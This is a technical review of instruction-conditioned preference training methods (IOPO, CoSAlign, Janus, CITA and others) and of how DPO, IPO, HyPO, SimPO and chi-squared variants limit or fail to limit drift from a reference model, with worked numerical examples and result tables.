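| Training | Qwen2-7B: TRACE | Qwen2-7B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no further training | 54.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
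| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1 | 52.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| DPO | 67.2 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 78.2 |

The TRACE columns cover requests with several constraints. IOPO's lead over DPO is small on TRACE and much larger on IFEval, where the Llama model scored lower after DPO than before it. However, the two methods differ in their data as well as their loss. The rejected answers were deliberately bad in the DPO data, while in the IOPO data they were good answers to a different instruction.

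A fairer comparison gave DPO both halves of each flipped pair, so that it trained on the same amount of text as IOPO. This improved DPO on IFEval with Qwen2-7B but lowered some scores on another benchmark, and IOPO stayed ahead. Zhang and colleagues attribute IOPO's lead to the way it models constraints. This comparison is the best evidence here that changing the loss can improve results beyond what flipped data achieves alone, but it measures how well models follow individual instructions. None of the tests pairs the same request with two opposing instructions to check whether the model switches its answer.

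They also trained versions that kept only the comparison between answers or only the comparison between instructions. Either change lowered scores by between 1.3 and 2.1 points on average, so both comparisons contribute. The full method needs about twice as much memory as DPO because it scores four combinations at a time, and it took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO.

### Target scores in the prompt

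An instruction can be a short tag instead of a sentence. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) puts a tag in front of the request, such as one asking for a helpfulness score of 5 or a harmlessness score of 1. The data contain four answers to each request, with ratings for several qualities, and the tag determines which answer is preferred.

If a tag requests a score of c for a quality and an answer is rated p, the answer gets −λ|p − c| points for that quality, so it loses points for missing the target in either direction. If no tag mentions the quality, the answer gets p points, so a higher rating is better. The answers are ranked by a weighted sum of their points across the qualities. The paper sets λ to 0.5. Suppose one answer is rated 5 for helpfulness and another is rated 2, and they are equal in every other way. The first answer is chosen if the tag asks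 for 5 and rejected if it asks for 2.

Changing the tag does not always change which answer is preferred. If the first answer has an honesty rating of 5 and the second has 3, then under a tag of helpfulness 2 the first scores −1.5 + 5 = 3.5 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the more helpful answer is still preferred. Some of the resulting data therefore do not train the model to use the instruction.

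Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 114,000 examples, including tagged ones, then ran DPO on 120,000 preference pairs selected as above. They compared this with ordinary DPO starting from the same fine-tuned model. They used GPT-4 to score helpfulness from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Helpfulness requested | Fine-tuning with tags | then ordinary DPO | then DPO conditioned on tags |
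|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

After fine-tuning alone, changing the tag's setting moved the helpfulness score over a usable range of 2.15 points. Ordinary DPO shrank that range to 0.37, while conditioning the preferences on the tag widened it to 5.63. Similarly, the gap in harmlessness between the low and high settings was 1.2 points after fine-tuning, slightly negative after ordinary DPO, and 6.1 after the conditioned version. Honesty was less orderly, scoring 6.86 at setting 2 but 6.32 at setting 3. An average helpfulness score of 1.29 could also reflect broken text as easily as deliberately unhelpful answers.

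Adding control did not lower the best helpfulness score, but asking for one quality lowered the score on the other. The model scored 4.09 on MT-Bench with the tag for maximum harmlessness, against 7.11 with the tag for maximum helpfulness. Switching to the helpfulness tag lowered its harmlessness score from 7.30 to 3.37. The reported average of 7.69 uses the most suitable tag for each benchmark. Any single tag gives an average between 5.92 and 6.71, which is no better than the best other method trained on the same data.

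Tags are easy to vary, but a user can request only the qualities that training included. *MOSAIC* (2026) develops the idea by learning a few special input vectors for each safety constraint while the language model stays frozen, so removing the vectors restores the original model exactly. *One Model for All* (2026) also aims for a single model that users can steer between competing goals after one training run. It calls this controllability, to distinguish it from alignment with one fixed preference.

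### Many written policies

Free text lets a deployer ask for things nobody anticipated, if training covers enough variety. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train on "safety configs", which describe the risky content a deployment allows. A games studio might permit violence and slurs but not severed limbs. Their method, CoSAlign, sorts risks into eight categories and pairs each training request with four configs, some that allow the risks the request involves and some that forbid them.

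GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed write the candidate answers. GPT-4o also judges each answer, which collects 0.1 error points for every allowed category of risk it contains, 3 for every forbidden one, and 1 if it fails to address the request. The chosen answer must contain no forbidden risk and have fewer error points than the rejected one. Applied to the neighbour request, the rule gives these totals:

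| Answer | Violence allowed | Violence forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to frighten him | 0.1 | 3 |
| Refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests a mediator | 0 | 0 |

The preference between the first two answers flips with the config. The mediator answer wins in both columns, assuming the judge accepts it as addressing the request. Pairs that contain it therefore train the model to be harmless and useful, but not to adjust its answer to the config.

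A refusal can also be preferred when the config allows only some of what the detailed answer involves. In one training example from the paper, the config allows financial crime and the user asks how to steal someone's identity. The detailed answer also involves privacy violations, which the config forbids, so the refusal is the chosen answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 122,000 such pairs, first by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then by DPO with β = 0.1. Their CoSA-Score is the average helpfulness of the answers, each rated from 0 to 1, with the rating made negative if the answer breaks the config. Refusals count as zero even when they are correct, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Three of the eight test configs allowed risk categories held out of training.

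| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score, seen configs | Score, unseen configs | Helpful but forbidden, seen | Helpful but forbidden, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, no training | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, fine-tuning only | 0.238 | 0.189 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, fine-tuning and DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

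CoSAlign and the untrained model both score lower on unseen configs than on seen ones. Compared with giving the untrained model the config, CoSAlign raises the score by 0.226 on seen configs and 0.202 on unseen ones, so most of what it learned carries over. Fine-tuning makes the model helpful but not careful, and it contributes less than the preference stage.

However, the trained model gave forbidden help more than twice as often as the untrained one, because it refused less. It was still as safe as before on four ordinary safety benchmarks, and its average over four capability tests fell only from 75.2 to 74.3. Training with LoRA gave much weaker control, with a score of 0.280 on seen configs when both stages used it. Gallego's small experiment also used LoRA, but with far simpler instructions.

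Zhang and colleagues also wrote CoSApien, a benchmark of five realistic configs with 40 requests each. One human annotator judged the responses, and CoSAlign scored 0.597. A fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.580 even after a human had replaced all its unsafe answers with refusals, so CoSAlign scored higher by being useful more often. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that reads the config. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, another test of configurable safety. They report that language models trained with it balance helpfulness and safety better.

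Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, apply the approach to personal taste. They took 66,000 requests and had GPT-4-Turbo write three system messages for each, describing different combinations of style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo then answered each request under each of its system messages, producing 197,000 answers. A preference example takes the form (I₁, X, y₁, y₂), where y₁ is the preferred answer to request X under system message I₁. The rejected answer, y₂, is a good answer to the same request, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote it for a different system message.

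Each request appears under only one of its three messages in the preference data, so the dataset has no full flipped pairs. A model could in principle memorise which answer wins for each request without using the message. But both answers come from the same writer, and if the choice of message is arbitrary, features such as length or polish don't predict the winner, so the only general rule that works across the dataset is one that depends on the message.

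GPT-4-Turbo graded answers from Janus, a Mistral-based model, on a scale of 1 to 5 across 921 test prompts with new system messages. Janus scored 4.14 after fine-tuning on a third of the data, and 4.24 after further training with DPO. A version trained with ORPO, a preference method that has no reference model, scored 4.18. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scored 3.93. Janus also improved on general helpfulness, and its probability of producing toxic text was 0.06, compared with 0.11 for Mistral's instruction-tuned model.

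The evidence for switching is weaker than these scores suggest. When Lee and colleagues left out the system message at test time, Janus's score dropped only slightly. They take this as a sign of robustness, but if a model does nearly as well without the instruction, the test is a poor measure of whether the model obeys it. A more relevant measure is the overlap in wording between answers to the same request under three different system messages, which was 0.23 for Janus and 0.26 for Mistral's version. Janus therefore varies its answers a little more, but they may not differ in the ways the messages specified.

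### Data costs, wrong labels and conflicting instructions

The methods differ most in what they need before training can begin.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Preference data | Tested on new instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | Instruction and preference | Request and both answers | Existing pairs, used twice | No |
| Configurable Preference Tuning | Instruction and preference | Request and both answers | 900 examples | No |
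| IOPO | Constraints and the answer that fits them | Task | Built from 119,345 instructions | Yes |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Score tag, and often the preference | Request and four rated answers | 120,000 pairs | No |
| CoSAlign | Safety config and often the preference | Request | 122,000 pairs | Yes |
| Janus | System message that defines the chosen answer | Request | 66,000 pairs | Yes |

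The methods that need the least new data have the least evidence of generalisation. Flipping requires no new answers, but training on two instructions cannot teach a model to follow a third. CoSAlign and Janus train on more varied instructions, but they need many answers from a stronger model, and their training data reflects that model's judgement.

Flipping a raw pair with the wrong label also produces a wrong reversed copy, and the two errors are consistent with each other. Even a correct label can become wrong when reversed. In CST, the original answer is supposed to suit the uncensored prompt, but if the model's first answer was already a refusal, the reversed example rewards one refusal over another. IOPO's filter for full marks guards against such errors. CoSAlign depends on automatic labels at several points, and human checkers agreed with its classifier of risky requests 83% of the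 time.

Long instructions create a subtler labelling problem because an answer can obey some parts and break others. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives an example with two answers, one satisfying constraints A to D and the other D to F. Labelling the first as preferred would teach the model to avoid satisfying E and F. The paper proposes reversing E and F in the instruction so that the first answer satisfies every constraint.

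Another way to make a preference pair is to have a model answer the same request twice, once under a positive system prompt and once under a negative one. *Icon²* (2025) rejects this method as too coarse and prone to reward hacking, and steers the model's internal activations instead. Crude contrasts can mislead, as Mao and colleagues' reversed length pairs did.

None of this settles what a model should do when instructions conflict. CST never uses its two prompts together. In an example from Controllable Preference Optimization, a model with tags for maximum helpfulness and honesty listed ways to hide money from the police, and adding a tag for maximum harmlessness made it suggest lawful financial planning instead. The result is sensible, but one hand-picked example can't establish a general rule. CoSApien tests the problem more directly with requests that the config allows only in part,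 such as a battle scene that includes racist jokes. CoSAlign produced unsafe answers most often on these requests, though they make up only 21 of the 200. A user may also try to overrule the system prompt, and CoSAlign relies on the provider to review configs and keep users from changing them.

### Switching without a separate KL anchor

None of the six methods adds a separate KL term to its preference loss. Five train with the ordinary DPO loss on instruction-dependent data, and IOPO rearranges the same log-ratios. The reference model still constrains the model through those log-ratios, so these results do not show that a model can switch without any constraint. The ORPO version of Janus comes closest to showing this because it uses no reference model, but its benchmark is a poor test of switching.

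Wanaskar and colleagues call CITA's explicit KL anchor mandatory. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with CST, which followed opposite prompts almost perfectly without one, or with the wide range of behaviour that Guo and colleagues obtained from their tags. In both the CST study and Guo and colleagues' study, a model trained with ordinary DPO failed to switch behaviour. Changing the preference data fixed this without changing the form of the loss, so missing or one-sided instructions are enough to explain those two failures.

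An added KL term could still make switching more reliable, or preserve it over longer training and across less similar instructions. None of these experiments tests this, because none compares training on the same flipped data with and without that term.

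## Does DPO already keep the model close to its reference?

DPO is derived from an objective that penalises drift from the reference model over every answer the policy might give. But its training loss depends on only two answers per example, the chosen and the rejected. A model can therefore reach a low loss while moving far from its reference on answers that the data don't contain.

Minimising the DPO loss would solve the original problem if the reward implied by the policy's log-ratios matched the true reward for every possible answer. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this unrealistic, because supervised learning can at best make the match good on average, over answers like those in the data. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* adds that the constraints of any real training run can also obscure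 the equivalence.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset contains the first two, and raters chose the first.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Unseen answer | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
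| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 1.39 |

The divergences are reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), in nats. Both policies make the chosen answer ten times as probable as the rejected one, so the gap between the two log-ratios is log 10, or 2.30. With β = 0.1, both policies have a margin of 0.23 and a loss of 0.585. But Policy A makes the chosen answer more probable, while Policy B cuts that answer's probability to a tenth of its original value and nearly always gives an answer that nobody rated.

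Any policy of the form (10t, t, 1 − 11t) has the same DPO loss, so minimising the loss doesn't select the one closest to the reference, which is about (0.66, 0.07, 0.27) with a divergence of 0.30. The RLHF objective would determine which policy is optimal, because it includes a reward for the third answer. Policy A is optimal if that reward exceeds the first answer's by 0.59β, and Policy B is optimal if the difference is 3.87β. The preference data contain no information about the third answer's reward.

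In this example, the divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, because the reference gives the unseen answer one time in five. Real answers can be hundreds of tokens long, and an unseen one might have a log-probability of −200 under the reference. A policy that always gave that answer would have a divergence of 200 nats.

The same gap affects switching between instructions. Suppose the dataset reverses the preference between the first two answers under an opposing instruction. A policy with probabilities (0.04, 0.004, 0.956) under one instruction and (0.004, 0.04, 0.956) under the other has a positive margin both times, so its loss is below 0.693. Yet it gives the third answer 95.6% of the time under both instructions. Flipped pairs make the model use the instruction to rank the two answers, but they don't make it give either of them. A test of switching therefore has to include the answers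 the model produces, as well as the odds between the two in the dataset.

The policy that training reaches, among those that are tied, depends on the reference it starts from and on how changing one answer's probability affects similar answers. These influences determine where the remaining probability goes, and the loss doesn't correct this if it goes to bad answers.

### Why β does not limit the drift

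β appears to control the distance from the reference, but it fails to do so when preferences are deterministic, meaning that raters always prefer the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives a preference of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, for any β above zero. Reaching a loss of 0.01 takes a gap of 46 with β = 0.1 and 9.2 with β = 0.5, but the loss gives no reason to stop there. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, conclude that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but can't change where training ends up.

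Raters disagree in practice, but datasets tend not to show it. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that a dataset commonly records two answers for each prompt. If each pair has only one label, the chosen answer appears to be preferred 100% of the time, even if only 60% of raters would have chosen it.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which every answer has its own parameter and no answer appears in more than one pair. The loss approaches its minimum for any policy that drives the probability of the rejected answers to zero and keeps that of the chosen ones above zero, even if the chosen answers are extremely rare. In the three-answer example, (0.001, 0, 0.999) does as well as (0.999, 0, 0.001). They consider the setting less artificial than it looks, because real policies have billions of parameters and real datasets have one or a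 few labels per pair.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a remedy for this kind of overfitting. Its objective replaces the reward with the probability that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer, and subtracts τ times the KL divergence from the reference. A probability can't exceed 1, so the benefit of drifting is limited. The optimal policy's divergence is at most 1/τ, since a policy beyond that distance would score worse than the reference itself. For preference pairs, the loss becomes

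L_IPO = E[(log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] − 1/(2τ))²].

The gap between log-ratios now has a finite target. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 148, and widening the gap beyond that increases the loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

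*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes this benefit to the finite target, not the squared loss. Ordinary DPO gets the same protection if its labels mark each preference as, say, 90% certain, which sets the target margin at 2.2.

A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss with the two answers still in the wrong order if the reference's log-odds favour the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ). This could easily happen with instructions. Suppose the reference's log-odds of refusing are 20 under a permissive instruction. IPO with τ = 0.1 would reduce them to 15 and stop, so the model would still refuse.

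IPO does not distinguish between Policies A and B either, because both have an IPO loss of zero when τ = 0.217. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO more generally for controlling the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its reference value.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

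Policy B shows extreme likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues explain why displacement can happen even with one prompt and single-token answers. A language model represents its input as a vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by comparing the hidden state with that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share.

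Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, negativity and emphasis, with "No" at (3, 0), "Never" at (4, 1) and "Yes" at (−3, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, −1). For each unit moved, the score of "No" falls by 3, that of "Never" falls by 5 and that of "Yes" rises by 3. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows, but probability shifts to the opposite answer, "Yes".

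The refusal experiment showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate more than halved, and the rate for Google's small Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on unsafe prompts that were not used in training.

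To find the harmful pairs, the researchers scored each pair by how similar the two answers' hidden states are. When they trained on subsets of 512 ordinary preference pairs, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more with higher-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls. In the refusal experiment, the improvement came from keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. The researchers also observed displacement with IPO.

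The implication for flipped pairs is uncertain. A refusal and a harmful answer are very different, so pairing them should cause less displacement than pairing two refusals. But the analysis by Razin and colleagues also shows that a chosen answer tends to lose more probability when it is rejected for another prompt. Every flipped pair has this property, since each answer is chosen under one instruction and rejected under the other. Razin and colleagues did not test instruction-conditioned data.

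Displacement can also be useful. Song and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, described by 16 features, in which the best answer never appeared in the preference data. DPO and an online reinforcement learning method both made the chosen answers less probable and the unseen best answer more probable, because they could generalise from features the answers shared. Without shared features, DPO moved probability to poor unseen answers. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is therefore a warning sign, but whether it does harm depends on which answers become more probable.

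### A penalty on only two answers

Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, show that the DPO loss also follows from a different starting problem. Here the penalty covers only the two answers in the data:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with the sum over y⁺ and y⁻ alone.

Let r_out be the highest reward of any unseen answer, and suppose the best policy gives that answer some probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability between it and y⁺ or y⁻ can't improve the objective. This requires

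π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − r_out)/β − 1) for y = y⁺ and y = y⁻.

If we solve for the reward and subtract r(x, y⁻) from r(x, y⁺), both r_out and the extra β cancel. This leaves β times the difference between the log-ratios, as in the usual derivation, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the same DPO loss.

The optimal policies are very different, though. If some unseen answer is at least as good as the chosen one, the exponent is −1 or lower for both answers in the data, so each falls to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. Suppose the first and third answers in the three-answer example have equal rewards and the second's reward is 2.30β lower. Both penalties then give odds of ten to one between the first two answers. But the full penalty leads to (0.625, 0.0625, 0.3125), which is 0.30 nats from the reference, while the penalty on two answers leads to about (0.147, 0.015,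 0.838), which is 1.01 nats from it.

The second derivation undermines the argument that DPO must restrain drift because its derivation includes a KL penalty over all answers. It doesn't prove that DPO training will end at the more distant policy, since the loss is compatible with both.

Asadi and colleagues propose two constraints to keep both probabilities from falling together. The logarithmic constraint requires the two log-ratios to sum to zero, so if one rises, the other must fall by the same amount. They add it to the DPO loss as λ times the square of the sum. In the earlier example, log-ratios of +1 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as −5 and −9. The squared sums are 4 and 196, so the new term penalises the displaced policy far more. The identity constraint keeps the total probability of the two answers at its reference value. In the three-answer example, odds of ten to one would then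 give (0.73, 0.07, 0.20). With more than one unseen answer, it would fix their total probability but not how it is divided among them.

In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 64,000 preference pairs. They tried both constraints, each with a squared and an absolute-value penalty, and averaged the results over ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to 200 held-out prompts. All four versions beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. The logarithmic version also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model.

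### A penalty on the policy's own answers

Song and colleagues analyse coverage, or how well the reference model represents the answers that a trained policy might give. *Global coverage* means that, for some constant C, no policy gives any answer more than C times its probability under the reference. They prove that DPO can guarantee a good policy only under this condition, and their bound on its error grows in proportion to C. If a policy might always give an answer that has a reference probability of one in a billion, C is at least a billion.

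Their proof that DPO can fail also uses three answers, but the reference can produce only two of them. If a DPO policy underestimates the rewards of those two answers by the same small amount, their probabilities add up to slightly less than 1, and the third answer gets the rest. With β = 0.1 and an error of 0.001, that is about 1%. Because the reference gives the third answer zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite. They prove a similar failure for IPO. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite, though possibly very large.

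RLHF needs only *local coverage*, which applies the coverage condition just to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the learned reward stays between −R and R, the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R/β, because its average reward can be at most 2R above the reference's and a larger KL penalty would outweigh that gain. The bound can be loose, allowing 20 nats when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

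Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), the method Song and colleagues propose, adds the missing penalty to DPO:

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the method computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs, then samples new answers from the current policy to estimate the divergence. It needs no reward model and no labels for the new answers, but generating them takes extra computation. In the three-answer example, a very small λ would break the tie in favour of (0.66, 0.07, 0.27).

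They first tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts with two Pythia models, averaging over three runs and using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO penalises the divergence directly, so its lower values are expected, and its higher win rates are better evidence that the penalty helps. Neither method keeps the model very close to its reference. Each summary had at most 53 tokens, so even HyPO's 49 nats is over 0.9 nats per token. After five passes over the data, the larger model had drifted further from its reference with DPO than with HyPO.

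Song and colleagues then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO reduced the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The averages on five capability tests were nearly equal. On summarisation, HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, and they suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better.

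HyPO's λ term has the same form as the KL penalty that Wanaskar and colleagues propose, so these results are good evidence that adding such a term can improve on DPO. But the experiments measured drift and general answer quality, and did not include opposing instructions.

### Reward-model distillation and the chi-squared penalty

Fisch and colleagues keep the simplicity of offline training but replace the preference labels with estimated rewards. They first train a reward model on the preference data, then adjust the policy so that β times the gap between two answers' log-ratios equals the gap between their estimated rewards. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2 gives a target log-ratio gap of 20, and the loss penalises overshooting and undershooting equally. This second stage needs no preference labels, so the training set can include many more answers. With a sufficiently diverse set, this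 *reward-model distillation* has the same solution as RLHF.

The reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which considers a family of plausible reward models and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. They show that this amounts to adding a KL term to the distillation loss. Song and colleagues classify it as a forward KL term, so estimating it doesn't require sampling from the policy during training. Forward KL also differs between Policies A and B, at 0.58 and 2.45 respectively.

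Distillation, especially its pessimistic version, performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. This suggests that the extra constraint helps most when the labels are a poor guide to what people want.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty may still be too weak even if it covers every answer. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference gives one time in a million. That answer adds only 0.01 × log 10,000, or 0.09 nats, to the reverse KL divergence. If the reward model wrongly gives the answer a very high reward, the penalty does little to discourage the policy from choosing it. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm, so the same answer contributes 0.01 × 10,000 =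 100.

χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO. Let z be π/π_ref, the ratio of an answer's probability under the model to its probability under the reference. DPO calculates its implicit reward from log z, whereas χPO uses z + log z because it combines KL and chi-squared penalties. Suppose that β = 0.1, the target margin is 2.2 and the rejected answer's probability stays at its reference value. To reach the margin, DPO has to make the chosen answer about 3.6 billion times as probable as it was under the reference, if the reference probability is small enough to allow it, while χPO has to make it only about 20 times as probable.

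χPO also breaks the tie in the three-answer example, because Policy A has a larger margin than Policy B under the new formula (3.43β against 2.39β). Other pairs of policies still tie, since the loss still uses only two answers per example.

In theory, χPO's advantage is in how much data it needs, which depends on how well the reference covers the good policy one hopes to find rather than every policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't give the same guarantee without a convexity condition that language models don't meet, and they include the approach of Fisch and colleagues in this criticism. The criticism doesn't overturn the gains on biased data, because a method without a worst-case guarantee can still do well in particular experiments.

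### Training without a reference model

Reference-free methods take the opposite approach and remove the constraint entirely. *SimPO* (2024) introduced one called Simple Preference Optimization, which uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

L_SimPO = −E log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π_θ(y⁻ | x) − γ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a target for how far the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. The loss contains no reference model and no KL term.

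One advantage of SimPO is that its reward depends directly on how likely the model is to generate an answer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that DPO can rank two answers correctly by its implicit reward while the model remains more likely to generate the rejected one. This matters for switching, as in the earlier case where DPO had a positive margin although the log-odds of refusing were still 15 under a permissive instruction. With 50 tokens in each answer and β = 10, SimPO's margin would be −3 even before subtracting γ, so it would still push strongly for a change of behaviour.

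*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also notes that training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 to 140 gigabytes less memory without a reference copy, and that there is no reference to become outdated as training continues. As *SimPO* acknowledges, DPO could be as memory-efficient as SimPO if developers ran the reference model separately from the preference training, though this isn't standard practice.

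*SimPO* reports consistently better results than existing methods across several training setups, but the SimPO loss does not rule out drift. If the three answers in the example have equal lengths, Policies A and B tie under SimPO as well, and widening the gap beyond γ still lowers the loss. Only the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training can limit drift. The *Guide* warns that SimPO gives a model more freedom to drift or collapse, and that it can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

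SimPO performs well without a KL term, which is evidence that preference training in general doesn't need one. It is weaker evidence about switching between alignment instructions, because a model can score well on general benchmarks while making little use of its instruction. Janus, for example, still scored well when Lee and colleagues removed its system message.

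## Why should an explicit KL penalty keep instructed behaviours apart?

HyPO's results suggest that a KL penalty on the policy's own answers can reduce drift and improve general answer quality. Wanaskar and colleagues go further and claim that a model can't switch reliably between instructed behaviours without such a penalty. One set of weights has to produce every behaviour, so training a model to be stricter under one instruction may also make it stricter under the others. A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model should then protect the behaviours that version already had.

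### The objective as written

CITA trains on instruction-dependent examples (I, X, y⁺, y⁻). The loss in the paper is

L_CITA = E[−log σ(β Δ_θ)] + λ E[KL(π_θ(· | I, X) ‖ π_ref(· | I, X))],

where Δ_θ = log π_θ(y⁺ | I, X) − log π_θ(y⁻ | I, X).

Δ_θ is the policy's log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and β sets how steeply the preference loss responds to it. The second term, the anchor, compares the policy with the frozen reference π_ref under the same instruction and request, over every answer the policy might give. Its weight is λ > 0. The paper's abstract also includes a term that penalises large gradients of Δ_θ, but the main derivation and the training procedure omit it.

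The preference term depends only on the policy's odds between two answers, whereas the DPO loss depends on how far training has changed those odds from the reference model's. The anchor is therefore the only part of the loss, as written, that ties the policy to the reference. The code that Wanaskar and colleagues ran instead uses the ordinary DPO loss and computes the anchor differently, so both terms tied the trained policy to the reference.

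Computing the preference loss from the policy's own odds, rather than from their change relative to the reference, helps the model learn to switch behaviour between instructions. In the earlier example, training moved the log-odds of refusing from 20 to 25 under the strict instruction and to 15 under the permissive one. DPO's loss was only 0.474, although the model would still refuse under both. With the same β of 0.1, the preference loss in CITA's objective as written averages 0.890, and nearly all of it comes from the permissive pair, where the policy still prefers refusing.

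The drawback is that answer length affects the loss. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a chosen answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100 give Δ_θ = −100. With β = 0.1, the loss on that pair is 10, even though the two answers are equally probable per token. SimPO avoids this by averaging over tokens.

### The argument for the anchor

The argument begins with the gradient of the preference term:

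−β E[(1 − P⁺)(∇ log π_θ(y⁺ | I, X) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻ | I, X))], where P⁺ = σ(β Δ_θ).

The factor β(1 − P⁺) shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen answer. With β = 0.1, it is 0.05 when the log-odds are 0, 0.0047 when they are 30 and 0.00025 when they are 60. Wanaskar and colleagues call this "self-quenching" and expect it to stop the pairs for one instruction from pushing the weights too far once the model has learned those pairs. DPO's gradient fades in the same way, so self-quenching alone is not a reason to add an explicit KL penalty.

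Until the model has learned a pair, however, training on it changes weights that the model uses for every instruction. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of refusing a request are 2 under the strict instruction and −2 under the permissive one, so it refuses 88% and 12% of the time. Suppose also that training on strict pairs raises both log-odds by 4, because the model uses nearly the same weights under both instructions. The trained model then refuses 99.8% of the time under the strict instruction and 88% under the permissive one, so the instruction has much less effect on how often it refuses.

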